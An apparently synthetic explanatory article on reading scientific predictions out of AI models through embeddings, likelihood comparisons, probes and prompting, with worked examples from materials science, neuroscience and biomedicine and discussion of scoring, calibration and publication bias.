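# Reading scientific expectations out of AI models: embeddings, likelihoods, probes and prompting

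## What it means to read an expectation out of a model

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text. Much of that text is scientific, and a program that continues a half-finished abstract well must have learned something about which results tend to follow from which methods. Some of what it learned may apply to experiments nobody has run yet. Researchers try to extract this information by measuring how close together a model places two terms, comparing the probabilities it gives to rival results, training a small classifier on its internal activity, or simply asking the model. Each of these procedures is a readout channel, meaning a way to turn a model's internals or outputs into a prediction. Calling that prediction an "expectation" does not imply that the model believes anything.

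Suppose a team wants to know whether blocking a receptor, R, strengthens or weakens fear memory in mice, and nobody has yet reported the answer. On the first day, the team gives each mouse a brief foot shock in a box. A day later, they put the mouse back in the box for three minutes without a shock, to reactivate the memory, and immediately afterwards inject it with either a drug that blocks R or saline. Two days after that, they return the mouse to the box and measure how much of the time it freezes. Cox, Faliagkas and colleagues used this design with a real receptor blocker in *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* (2022), and defined freezing as the absence of all movement except breathing and heartbeat. Less freezing in the treated mice than in the saline mice would mean the drug had weakened the memory, and more would mean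 the drug had strengthened it.

### The parts of a model that carry a prediction

A model here is a neural network together with its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Its training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. An unresolved finding, for a given model, is a scientific question whose answer nobody had reported by that model's cutoff. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built a test from experiments published after 31 March 2025, later than the cutoffs of the models they examined. A model with a cutoff in 2026 may have been trained on those papers, in which case the test would measure its memory of the results.

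A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes token probabilities, one for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the likelihood of the whole text. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token.

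An embedding is also a list of numbers, or vector, but it represents a word, a sentence or a document. Items that occur in similar contexts get vectors that lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* contrasts older methods, which give each word a single fixed vector, with language models, whose vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. For example, an older method would give "receptor" the same vector in a sentence about fear as in one about insulin, while a language model would give it a different vector in each.

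Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in a chat window. A base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, but the second stage can disturb the probabilities that the first stage produced.

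### Four channels on the receptor study

The embedding channel takes the name of R and a phrase such as "fear memory" and returns a cosine similarity, say 0.42. That number means little alone, but it becomes a prediction when the researcher also computes it for 200 other receptors and finds that R ranks ninth. Materials scientists have ranked compounds this way by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric". The channel is better at identifying which receptors are related to fear memory than at predicting the direction of an effect, since sentences about strengthening a memory and sentences about weakening one share most of their vocabulary.

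The researcher uses the likelihood channel by writing two abstracts of the study, identical except that one reports less freezing and the other more. The model assigns a probability to each abstract, and the more probable one is the prediction. The comparison may come down to a single word. For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "less" and 0.12 to "more" after "mice that received the blocker froze".

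To train a linear probe, a researcher first collects several hundred older receptor studies with known results, gives the model a description of each one without the result, and records a hidden state. A linear classifier then learns a weight for every number in that hidden state, so that the weighted sum separates the studies in which memory weakened from those in which it strengthened. This training does not change the model. Given a description of the R study, the probe might return 0.71 for "weakens".

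In direct generation, the researcher asks the question in ordinary language and the model generates a prose answer. The answer might be that blocking R probably weakens the memory, with a reason and, if the researcher asked for a figure, a confidence level such as 70%.

| Channel | Access needed | Labels needed | Form of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Vectors for words or documents | None to compute the score | A similarity for each candidate, hence a ranking |
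| Likelihood | Token probabilities for a text the researcher supplies | None, but someone must write the rival outcomes | A probability for each outcome; the gap between them serves as confidence |
| Linear probe | Hidden states, which in practice means the weights | Past studies with known results | A score or probability for each outcome |
| Direct generation | Text in and text out | None; solved examples in the question are optional | A written answer, a number or a ranked list, with stated confidence on request |

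The requirements in the access column often determine which channels researchers can use. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, could use the likelihood channel only because they had the weights of the models they tested. Companies that sell online access to a model often return only text. Sehwag and colleagues gave the lack of token probabilities as one reason for relying on the confidence that models state in words. Researchers can therefore usually question the strongest commercial models directly but cannot probe them. When different channels are used on different models, it is easy to mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the channels.

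One reason to read expectations out of models is that a laboratory that knew which experiments would probably disappoint could run the others first. Another comes from a proposal in AI safety called microscope AI. Its earliest full statement seems to be *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a forum post of November 2019 in which Evan Hubinger set out the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Instead of building an AI agent that acts in the world, people would train a model to predict data, inspect what it had learned, and use those insights to guide their own actions. The post contrasts this with an oracle, a system that is useful for its answers. In its example, Google Translate is the oracle, and the microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate. Direct generation uses a model as an oracle. Probes come closer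 to the microscope, though a probe gives a prediction about R without showing the pattern behind it. Separate research on eliciting latent knowledge examines whether a model encodes more than it states. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and Hubinger's later *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) left open how competitively people could extract what a predictor had learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists some small-scale working examples, including chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.

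### Scoring a prediction against later findings

To score a readout, researchers gather papers published after the model's training cutoff, hide the results, and compare the predictions with them. A late publication date makes it less likely that the model saw the results in training, but a preprint may have revealed them before the cutoff, which is an example of leakage.

The simplest format is forced choice. To build BrainBench, Luo and colleagues took abstracts from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and altered the results, leaving the background and methods unchanged. The test-taker picks the original from each pair. Accuracy is the share of correct picks, so guessing gives a clear baseline of 50%. The format is easy to score, but whoever writes the options has already done some of the scientist's work by choosing which outcomes to consider. For R, they have decided that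 the interesting question is whether freezing goes up or down, and the test-taker can't choose "no difference".

The scoring rule can change the score expected from guessing. When a researcher shows a model both options in one question, its choice may depend on which comes first. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), which tested models on pairs of research ideas, therefore asked each question twice with the order swapped and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule. Reading likelihoods avoids the order effect if the researcher gives the model each abstract separately, as Luo and colleagues did.

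Ranking suits questions with many candidates. Suppose a readout ranks ten receptors by how likely they are to affect fear memory, and later papers report an effect for three of them, those ranked first, third and sixth. Precision among the top k is the share of the first k candidates that turned out to have an effect. For k = 3 it is two out of three, while a random order would average three out of ten.

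AUROC measures the ranking across the whole list. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative, and random guessing gives 0.5. The three positives and seven negatives form 21 pairs. The positives rank above 7, 6 and 4 negatives respectively, which makes 17 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

These two measures can differ widely when positives are rare. Suppose that only ten of 10,000 compounds work, and that a model ranks all ten near position 500. The AUROC is about 0.95, a high score, but a laboratory that can test only the top hundred finds nothing. For choosing experiments, the more useful measure is precision at the number of compounds the laboratory can test.

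Free answers come closest to what a scientist would want and are the hardest to grade. Sehwag and colleagues had experts write between one and ten grading criteria for each open question and set an acceptable range for each numerical one. A prediction that freezing will fall from 60% to 40% of the session counts as correct if it is within the range. The experts have to judge how wide the range should be, and there is no natural guessing rate to compare the results with. Accuracy in their test was generally highest for multiple choice, lower for free answers and lowest for numerical questions, so a percentage from one format is a poor guide to accuracy in another.

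A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 forced-choice questions, 50 with 60% confidence and 50 with 90% confidence. It gets 30 of the first group right, which matches its confidence, but only 35 of the second, which is 70%. A laboratory that relied on the 90% figure would expect five wrong answers in that group and get fifteen. The confidence is still informative, because the model is right more often when it is more confident. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful, however. The model's overall accuracy is 65%, so if it gave 65% confidence for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a laboratory choose between experiments.

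Papers use "calibrated" in both a strict and a loose sense. The strict sense requires that answers given with 80% confidence be right 80% of the time, while the loose sense requires only that accuracy rise with confidence. Luo and colleagues tested the loose sense by measuring confidence as the difference in perplexity between two abstracts, which is roughly how much less predictable one was for the model than the other. They sorted the test cases into 20 bins by that difference and checked whether accuracy rose from bin to bin. Testing the strict sense would require converting the perplexity differences into probabilities.

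### What gets published and what is true

All of these scores use the published record as the answer key, and that record can differ from the truth. A readout can match the publication target, which is what the literature will go on to study and report, but miss the truth target, which is what is true, or the reverse.

Suppose an embedding ranking puts a little-known compound first among drugs that might weaken fear memory, but no laboratory ever tests it because it is expensive to make. Ten years later, any score based on papers published since the ranking counts the compound as a miss, even though it may work. Now suppose the R blocker does nothing, but a laboratory tests it on a handful of mice, finds a difference between the groups by chance, and publishes the result. The same kind of score would count a readout that predicted "weakens" as a hit.

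A real example of this comes from research on fear memory. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2021), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, examined the claim that certain drugs, given around the time an animal recalls a fear, make it lose that fear. They had tried to repeat published results with the sedative midazolam in rats. Two of their seven exact replications succeeded, both run by the original experimenter in the original laboratory, and the average effect across their own midazolam studies was close to zero. But all 15 published papers they found on the same drug and procedure contained at least one positive experiment.

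Schroyens and colleagues then reviewed 52 papers on four commonly used drugs. If every result were published, small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, because small samples are noisy. In this literature, small studies tended to report large effects, and there were fewer non-significant results than expected. The researchers acknowledge that real differences between laboratories can produce a similar pattern, but the pattern remained after they adjusted for research group and drug. Publication bias is the most likely explanation, especially given their own failures to replicate.

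One of the four drugs was propranolol, which blocks a receptor for noradrenaline, so it is about as close to the invented study as a real drug can be. Published experiments in rats had produced conflicting results, sometimes at the same dose. Cox and colleagues gave propranolol to mice in a series of experiments that varied the shock and other parts of the training. Despite earlier positive reports, they saw small and inconsistent effects at best.

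A model trained on such a literature would probably give "weakens" the higher probability for R, and the next published paper might well report weakening. If nine in ten published studies of this type report weakening, but the drugs really weaken memory in only five cases out of ten, a readout that gives 90% to "weakens" would be perfectly calibrated to published results. It would also be badly overconfident about the drugs' real effect in mice, and the usual scores would not reveal this.

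Benchmark builders cannot easily avoid this, because the published result is often the only answer they have. They could restrict a test to registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, so that null results are published as readily as positive ones, but this would make the test set much smaller. For R, the fairest test would use a registered experiment with enough mice to detect a modest effect, and would include "no difference" among the possible answers.

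## Ranking candidates by embedding similarity

A thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into a voltage. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) used word2vec to assign vectors to words, then ranked thousands of compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric". Their predictions were the high-ranking compounds that nobody seemed to have studied for this purpose. Word2vec is far smaller than a large language model and does nothing except assign these vectors, so a reader can follow the whole calculation from the text to the ranking.

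### How word2vec learns its vectors

Skip-gram, the version of word2vec used here, moves through a text one word at a time. It takes the current word as the target and the words within a fixed distance as its context, and adjusts its vectors so that the target predicts the context better. For example, if an abstract contains the phrase "the chalcopyrite CuGaTe₂ is a semiconductor with a narrow band gap", the context words for the target CuGaTe₂ include "chalcopyrite" and "semiconductor".

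Every word has two vectors, as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) sets out. The input vector, also known as the word embedding, represents the word when it is the target. The output vector represents the same word when it appears in the context of another. Both start as random numbers. To score how strongly a target w predicts a context word c, the program takes the dot product of the input vector v(w) and the output vector u(c), which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

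p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(j) · v(w))

The sum runs over every word j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Training raises the probability of the context words that appear in the text. LiCoO₂ and LiMn₂O₄, for example, both appear near words such as "cathodes" and "electrochemical", so training gives them similar vectors. Tshitoyan and colleagues found that the five compounds closest to LiCoO₂ were all cathode materials for lithium-ion batteries, although word2vec treats a chemical formula as a meaningless string of characters.

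Their vocabulary had about 500,000 words, so computing the full sum at every step would be slow, and they used a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real pair of target and context words, the program draws 15 random words and learns to tell the real context word from them.

Once training ends, the researcher compares vectors by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Replacing b with (30, 40) gives a cosine of 1, because (30, 40) points in the same direction as a and the cosine does not depend on length.

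### Why the thermoelectric score is close to a likelihood

Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked compounds by comparing the output vector of each one with the word embedding of "thermoelectric". Training combines these two vectors to predict whether the compound will appear near the word, so the researchers interpret the ranking as the likelihood that a compound will occur with "thermoelectric" in an abstract, even if it has never done so before. The more obvious method, comparing the word embedding of each compound with that of "thermoelectric", would measure whether the two words appear in similar surroundings.

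This interpretation is nearly right, and the mathematics shows where it needs adjusting. The computer scientists Levy and Goldberg worked out in 2014 what skip-gram with negative sampling converges to, and *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) gives a short version of the proof. Let x be the dot product for a pair of words, n(w,c) the number of times they occur together, n(w) and n(c) the number of pairs containing each one, N the total number of pairs, and k the number of random words per real one. The pair contributes this much to the quantity that training maximises:

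n(w,c) log σ(x) + k [n(w) n(c) / N] log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Setting the slope to zero and solving for x gives:

x = log [n(w,c) N / (n(w) n(c))] − log k

The logarithm of the bracketed ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If a compound appears near "thermoelectric" 20 times as often as chance would produce, and k is 15, then x is log 20 − log 15, or about 0.29. The formula divides by the compound's frequency, so a compound does not score highly merely because it is common. Tshitoyan and colleagues also scaled both vectors to length one before multiplying them, which discards some of the information in x. The result is best read as an association score that is related to a probability but is not itself a probability.

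Word2vec can make predictions about compounds that have never occurred near "thermoelectric", even though the formula would make x minus infinity for them because n(w,c) = 0. The proof assumes vectors long enough for every pair of words to take its own value, but these vectors had only 200 numbers each, so word2vec has to compress the table of associations. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) describes the result as a low-rank approximation of that table. Compounds that share many neighbours therefore get similar scores for "thermoelectric" too, whether or not they have ever appeared beside it.

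The predictions come from this compression. No abstract linked CsAgGa₂Se₄, one of the highest-ranked compounds, to thermoelectrics, but its vectors associated it with "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, most have a band gap, and many materials used in optoelectronics also work as thermoelectrics. A chemist could check each of these links, whereas the links behind a large language model's predictions are harder to check.

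### What the thermoelectric tests measured

The researchers collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and trained word2vec on the 1.5 million that a classifier had marked as relevant to inorganic materials. Vectors trained on all of Wikipedia, about ten times as much text, did substantially worse on analogies from materials science, so more text would not necessarily have helped.

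They first compared the ranking with power factors calculated by density functional theory, which estimates a material's properties from quantum mechanics. The power factor combines the voltage a material produces with its electrical conductivity, and good thermoelectrics need a high one. Calculated values were available for 9,483 compounds in the text, of which 7,663 had never appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword. The ten of these that word2vec ranked highest averaged 40.8 μW K⁻² cm⁻¹, against 11.5 for all 7,663 and 17.0 for the known thermoelectrics. This test bears on whether the predictions are true, because the calculation does not depend on what scientists choose to study.

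They then compared the word2vec ranking with laboratory measurements, which existed for 83 compounds in the text. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factors and 0.52 with zT, the standard overall measure of thermoelectric quality. A value of 1 would mean that the two orders agreed completely, and 0 that they were unrelated. This comparison also tests whether the ranking is accurate, but not whether it can forecast results. The measurements came from a review published in 2013 and the abstracts ran to 2018, so the text may already have described which of these compounds performed well. The computed power factors had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured ones. They are therefore a rough standard for judging the ranking, and the result for the top ten deserves less confidence than its size suggests.

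The test closest to forecasting used 18 collections of abstracts, each ending before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018. The researchers trained vectors separately on each collection, took the 50 highest-ranked compounds that nobody had yet linked to thermoelectrics, and checked the later literature. On average, these compounds were eight times more likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years than a randomly chosen unstudied compound. Rankings for "photovoltaics", "topological insulator" and "ferroelectric" showed similar trends.

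This last test counted a compound as a hit if the later literature reported it alongside a thermoelectric keyword, so a compound reported to be a poor thermoelectric could also count. Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The test can't measure that directly, because it counts only compounds that people later studied.

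The five highest-ranked compounds from the 2009 collection included CuGaTe₂, which scientists reported on in 2012 and which became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Eight or nine years after ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄ would first have entered the top five, papers suggested that they were good thermoelectrics. Nobody had studied the other two, HgZnTe and SmInO₃, by 2019, and the researchers point out that these contain toxic or expensive elements. Both count as misses in the score, although their thermoelectric performance remains unknown.

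The eightfold advantage also depends heavily on the comparison group. When the researchers compared their predictions with random compounds that had a computed band gap above zero, the advantage fell to threefold, so much of the apparent gain comes from a single physical criterion that any materials scientist would apply. The collection also missed some earlier studies. A search by hand found that scientists had already studied 48 of the first 150 predictions from the full collection as thermoelectrics, in papers outside it. Those 48 support the ranking, since word2vec was not trained on those papers, but they also mean that specialists may already have known about some of the hits in the historical test.

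### Compounds that the text never mentions

Word2vec has no vector for a word absent from its training text, so it cannot rank a newly invented compound. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the future applications of any stoichiometric inorganic material*, addressed this with MIMICK, a second program that builds a vector from the spelling of a word. They trained it to reproduce the existing word2vec vectors of formulas from the formulas' characters. It could then produce vectors for formulas that were not in word2vec's training text, because the spelling of a formula shows which elements the compound contains.

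For compounds already in the text, the new vectors did about as well as the old ones overall. Using literature up to 2001, Wu and colleagues picked 50 candidates for each of three uses and checked them against papers published by 2019. Their method was right for 46% of the thermoelectric candidates, 28% of the dielectric ones and 44% of the photovoltaic ones. They also reran the method of Tshitoyan and colleagues, which was right for roughly 30%, 26% and 62%. Between a quarter and two thirds of the candidates therefore became hits over 18 years, which gives a sense of the absolute hit rate behind a claim such as "eight times more likely".

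For compounds absent from the training text, the best accuracies were 66% for thermoelectrics, 62% for dielectrics and 42% for photovoltaics. Wu and colleagues compare these with best results of 38%, 40% and 36% for existing compounds and conclude that their method works even better on new ones. But the two groups are not equivalent, because the researchers took the new compounds from papers published after the cutoff. Every new compound was therefore certain to appear in a later paper, and many chemists make a new compound with a particular use in mind. Many of the existing compounds might never be written about again.

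In a smaller test, they took 21 new compounds from 2022 papers in the journal *Advanced Materials* and used their method to choose among 14 applications for each. The top choice matched the reported application for 16 compounds. Random choices would have matched one or two. This is good evidence that a compound's composition, combined with past literature, indicates what chemists will use it for. A chemist who knew the field might do as well by looking at the formula, and the test did not measure how well any of the compounds performed.

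### How much of a ranking is a forecast of attention

If a ranking predicts what scientists will study, information about the scientists should improve it. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) tested this by replacing the text of abstracts with random walks through the network of papers and authors. A walk starts at a property such as "thermoelectric" and moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to one of that paper's authors or materials at random, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on for up to 20 steps. Sourati and Evans then deleted the authors from each walk and trained skip-gram on the remaining sequence of materials as if it were a sentence.

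The authors still influence the result, because they determine which materials appear in the same sequence. Suppose one chemist has published on thermoelectrics and on compound M, and has a co-author who works on compound N. A walk can pass through both chemists and produce the sequence "thermoelectric, M, N", even if no paper mentions all three. Such sequences tend to raise the cosine similarity between "thermoelectric" and N.

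Sourati and Evans used literature from before 2001 to select 50 materials for each of three properties, then checked their selections against publications through 2018. Their selections were on average about twice as precise as those of the word2vec method. In a test on about 4,000 approved drugs and 100 diseases, taking authors into account raised precision by 43%.

Their most striking result came from ranking the same drugs for COVID-19 using literature from before 2020. They counted a drug as a hit if it entered a COVID-related clinical trial, regardless of the trial's outcome. By the end of 2020, 38% of the top 50 drugs from the random-walk vectors were hits. The figure was 36% for a simpler score, the probability that a walk leads from "coronavirus" to the drug through one or two authors, and 10% for word2vec, which was trained on the text alone. The increase from 10% to 38% is 280%,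 though Sourati and Evans describe it as an improvement of up to 400%.

The word2vec result looks even weaker given how many drugs were tested. By early August 2021, 279 drugs from the pool, about 7%, had entered a trial, so a random list would have had a precision of about 7%, compared with 12% for word2vec and 42% for the better author-based lists. Researchers tried so many drugs in those months that entering a trial was a poor indication that a drug worked. In this case the author-based ranking was very good at predicting which drugs doctors would test, but the study gives no figure for how many of them helped patients.

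Who has worked with whom does not affect whether a compound is a good thermoelectric, so if adding authors makes a ranking better at predicting publications, the ranking must partly predict which materials scientists will think of trying. Two further results support this. Scientists tended to study a material sooner when more of them had published on both the material and the property, although the relationship was weak for diseases, with an average correlation of −0.18 among the 67 diseases where it was statistically significant. The same walks also predicted who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors ranked most likely to discover new thermoelectrics or ferroelectrics, 40% published such a discovery within a year.

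Authors accounted for only part of the improvement. Walks that passed only through materials also predicted better than word2vec, probably because they left out the vague words common in titles and abstracts. In a separate experiment that isolates the authors' contribution more cleanly, Sourati and Evans trained a different kind of neural network on the full network of papers, and again after removing every author. Precision fell from 62% to 48% for thermoelectrics, from 58% to 50% for ferroelectrics and from 74% to 58% for photovoltaics. Authors therefore mattered, but the materials mentioned in past papers accounted for most of the predictive power.

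The attention a material receives is also hard to separate from whether it works, because experts are more likely to study materials that they have good reason to think will work. Sourati and Evans tried to separate the two with a ranking that combined each material's word2vec similarity to the property with its distance from that property in the network of authors. A setting called β controlled the balance. At β = 0 the ranking used only similarity, while higher values favoured materials unfamiliar to the scientists working on the property.

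As β rose, scientists later published on fewer of the predicted materials and took longer to reach most of those they did study. For COVID-19, none of the drugs chosen with β above 0.4 entered a trial during the period. But the quality of the candidates, measured by average scores from physical theory or protein data, stayed high until β reached about 0.4. At moderate settings, around 0.2 to 0.3, these scores were often higher than those of the discoveries scientists published. If the rankings had predicted only attention, quality should have fallen as quickly as attention did.

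This is a reasonable reply to the worry about attention. Similarity scores seem to carry some information about merit even after the familiar candidates are removed, and a test based on publication would count most of the unfamiliar ones as failures. But the evidence for their merit comes from calculations, and only 178 of the 404 properties had a suitable calculation. For thermoelectrics, the measure of merit was again the power factor computed with density functional theory, which had matched experiments only loosely in the work of Tshitoyan and colleagues. Laboratory tests of a few dozen of the unfamiliar candidates would provide much stronger evidence.

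### Extending a trend and turning it back into text

Word2vec ranks names, but scientists usually want a full hypothesis. In *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026) developed ForeSCITE, a system that uses vectors for whole conclusions. They took the conclusions of about three million biomedical abstracts published up to 31 March 2023 and used an encoder model to turn each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They then grouped the vectors by topic into 407 clusters.

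Within each cluster, they trained a linear classifier to separate the oldest quarter of the conclusions from the newest. Researchers use the same kind of classifier to probe language models, but here it worked on the encoder's vectors. Its accuracy on conclusions held out from training averaged 0.847 across the clusters. The classifier's weights define a direction v, of length one, that points from older conclusions towards newer ones. ForeSCITE takes the vector z of an existing conclusion and moves it a distance α along that direction:

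z′ = z + αv

A language model then turns the new vector into a written conclusion. Chang and colleagues trained this decoder to reproduce the text of real conclusions from their vectors.

High accuracy at telling old conclusions from new ones does not show that the direction leads to true findings. New conclusions differ from old ones partly because scientists have learned more, but also because methods, funding and vocabulary change. A classifier could probably date many papers from the techniques they mention. Moving along the direction therefore extends a trend in the literature, which may include fashions.

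Chang and colleagues compared ForeSCITE with five ways of prompting Llama 3 8B, the small open model on which they had built the decoder. Three differently worded prompts gave the model an existing conclusion and asked for a future one. The other two prompts also supplied the five most similar conclusions from the past literature, and one of those two asked the model to revise its first answer to make it more original. To score the methods, the researchers extracted pairs of biomedical entities, such as a gene and a disease, from each generated hypothesis. A pair was a hit if it was absent from the earlier conclusions but appeared in one published after the cutoff. At ForeSCITE's best settings, about 2% of its pairs were hits, a higher rate than any of the prompting methods achieved.

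The comparison is weak evidence of how ForeSCITE would fare against a strong model in 2026. Llama 3 8B is small, and the prompting methods used it without further training, while ForeSCITE's decoder was also trained on biomedical conclusions. The scoring rule also penalises caution, because a prompted model that mostly repeats known pairs will get few hits even if everything it writes is correct.

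Chang and colleagues also calculated how often random choices would have produced a hit, and these figures are more informative than the comparison with prompts.

| How the pairs were chosen | Share that were hits |
|---|---|
| At random from all unseen pairs | 0.00095% |
| At random, favouring well-connected entities | 0.689% |
| By ForeSCITE at its best settings | About 2% |

The middle row is a degree-weighted baseline, which picks entities in proportion to the number of others they have already appeared with. It ignores biology but produces about 700 times as many hits as a uniform random choice, because scientists keep writing about popular genes and diseases. ForeSCITE produces about three times as many hits as this baseline. Compared with a uniform random choice, the same result would look like a 2,000-fold improvement.

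The factor of three is only approximate. The random methods chose only unseen pairs, while ForeSCITE's 2% is a share of all its pairs, including those already in the literature, so its hit rate among unseen pairs must be higher. But the comparison also favors ForeSCITE in one way, because it starts from real conclusions and stays close to a topic, while the degree-weighted method may combine a popular cancer gene with a popular eye disease. A baseline that chose popular entities within the same topic would be harder to beat. The 200 receptors in the fear memory example could be checked similarly by ranking them by how many papers mention them, without using the phrase "fear memory", and counting how many later hits that list finds.

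Possible leakage also complicates the result. Chang and colleagues give March 2023 as the cutoff of the Llama model behind the decoder, and they trained the decoder only on conclusions from before that date. But they used an existing encoder, bge-large-en-v1.5, and don't give dates for the text it was trained on. If that text included later papers, the encoder could have placed terms closer together because of findings that ForeSCITE was supposed to predict. They acknowledge that splitting the literature by date does not remove every source of leakage.

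Hits of this kind do not confirm hypotheses. Two entities can appear in the same conclusion because a drug cured a disease, made it worse or had no effect, and the score does not distinguish between these outcomes. A miss does not refute a hypothesis either, because the pair may already have been in the earlier literature, or scientists may not yet have tested it, since the later papers covered little more than two years.

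The researchers also generated 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses a patient's modified immune cells. GPT-5 scored each for novelty, and two immunology cell biologists reviewed the 240 with the highest scores. They judged 37 to be both novel and biologically plausible, which is 15% of those they reviewed and 2.5% of the total. They did not review hypotheses from the prompting methods, so the review didn't test whether ForeSCITE does better than asking a model directly.

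One hypothesis was that CAR-T cells, engineered to recognise tumours through a receptor called NKG2D, could be used against synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer. In 2026, another group reported that such cells controlled the tumours in mice. This result supports a specific prediction, but Chang and colleagues chose the example after the later papers had appeared, and they say that their selected cases do not establish a success rate.

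### What similarity cannot say about the receptor

In the fear memory example, R ranked ninth of 200 receptors. This rank suggests R is worth testing, but it doesn't indicate whether blocking R makes mice freeze less or more.

Word2vec strengthens the association between two words when they appear close together. In earlier abstracts, "blocking R reduced freezing", "blocking R did not reduce freezing" and "activating R reduced freezing" would all strengthen the association between "R" and "freezing", although they support different conclusions about the receptor. Word2vec treats "not" like any other context word, and Tshitoyan and colleagues configured their training to skip many occurrences of the 400 or so most common words, which probably include "not". They argue that negation did limited harm in their study because abstracts tend to emphasise positive results, and they expect it to be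 a greater problem in full papers.

Adding a word for the direction of the effect does not solve the problem. A researcher could check whether R is closer to "impaired" or "enhanced", but these two words probably have similar vectors, and even a clear difference would be ambiguous. R might be close to "impaired" because blocking the receptor impairs memory, because activating it does, or because many papers study R in animals whose memory was already impaired.

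Similarity doesn't measure the size of an effect either. Suppose mice freeze for 60% of a session, and blocking receptor A lowers that to 55%, while blocking receptor B lowers it to 20%. If nearly every paper on A is about fear memory and most papers on B are about blood pressure, A will probably have the higher cosine with "fear memory", because a larger share of its mentions occur near that phrase.

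Vectors for whole sentences can preserve more of this information. ForeSCITE can produce a hypothesis that states a direction, such as "blocking R weakens fear memory", but its automatic score uses only the pair of terms, so "strengthens" would get the same score. Chang and colleagues discuss an example where this matters, a ForeSCITE hypothesis that switching off two genes, one of them TCF3, would keep CAR-T cells from becoming exhausted. As part of the rationale, they cite a later study in which TCF3 helped preserve a population of T cells that were not yet fully exhausted. Taken at face value, though, that finding is a reason to leave TCF3 switched on. They note that nobody has tested switching off both genes together.

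## Comparing the likelihood of alternative outcomes

The likelihood channel can indicate whether blocking R weakens or strengthens fear memory, which embedding similarity could not do, because it compares the probabilities that a model gives to written versions of both outcomes.

### From token probabilities to a choice

For a text X made of tokens x₁ to xₜ, the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

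log p(X) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Logarithms turn a product of hundreds of small numbers into a manageable sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity turns the sum into an average per token:

PPL(X) = exp(−log p(X) / t)

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a geometric average probability of one in ten per token. In BrainBench, Luo and colleagues computed the perplexity of both versions of an abstract and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

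Suppose two versions of the abstract on receptor R are each 250 tokens long and differ in one word, with one reporting "reduced" freezing and the other "increased" freezing. Suppose the model gives "reduced" a probability of 0.12 and "increased" 0.04, and gives every other token the same probability in both versions. The log-likelihoods then differ by log 0.12 − log 0.04 = log 3, or 1.10 nats. Perplexity averages this difference over 250 tokens, so the perplexities differ by a factor of exp(1.10/250) ≈ 1.0044, or only 0.44%. If the "reduced" version has a perplexity of 10.00, the "increased" version has 10.04.

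The preference is stronger than it looks from those two numbers. If one of the two versions must be right, the model's implied probability for "reduced" is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 75%. In general, a log-probability gap of g nats implies a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) for the more likely version.

Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the difference in perplexity between two versions of an abstract. Perplexity averages over every token, even when a single word decides the outcome, so this difference depends on the text's length and general predictability as well as the strength of the model's preference. The difference is roughly the perplexity multiplied by the gap in log-likelihood, in nats, and divided by the number of tokens. In a 250-token abstract, a difference of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of 3.7 nats if the lower perplexity is 10, but 7.4 nats if it is 5. The log-likelihood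 gap would therefore be a cleaner measure for ranking test cases.

A gap of 3.7 nats between two outcomes implies a 98% preference for the likelier one. Differences of a few hundredths or tenths are typical in the examples Luo and colleagues plotted for the model Mistral-7B, which was right in 83% of cases. If most of its choices implied a preference near 98%, the implied probabilities would be badly overconfident, even though accuracy rises with the size of the difference.

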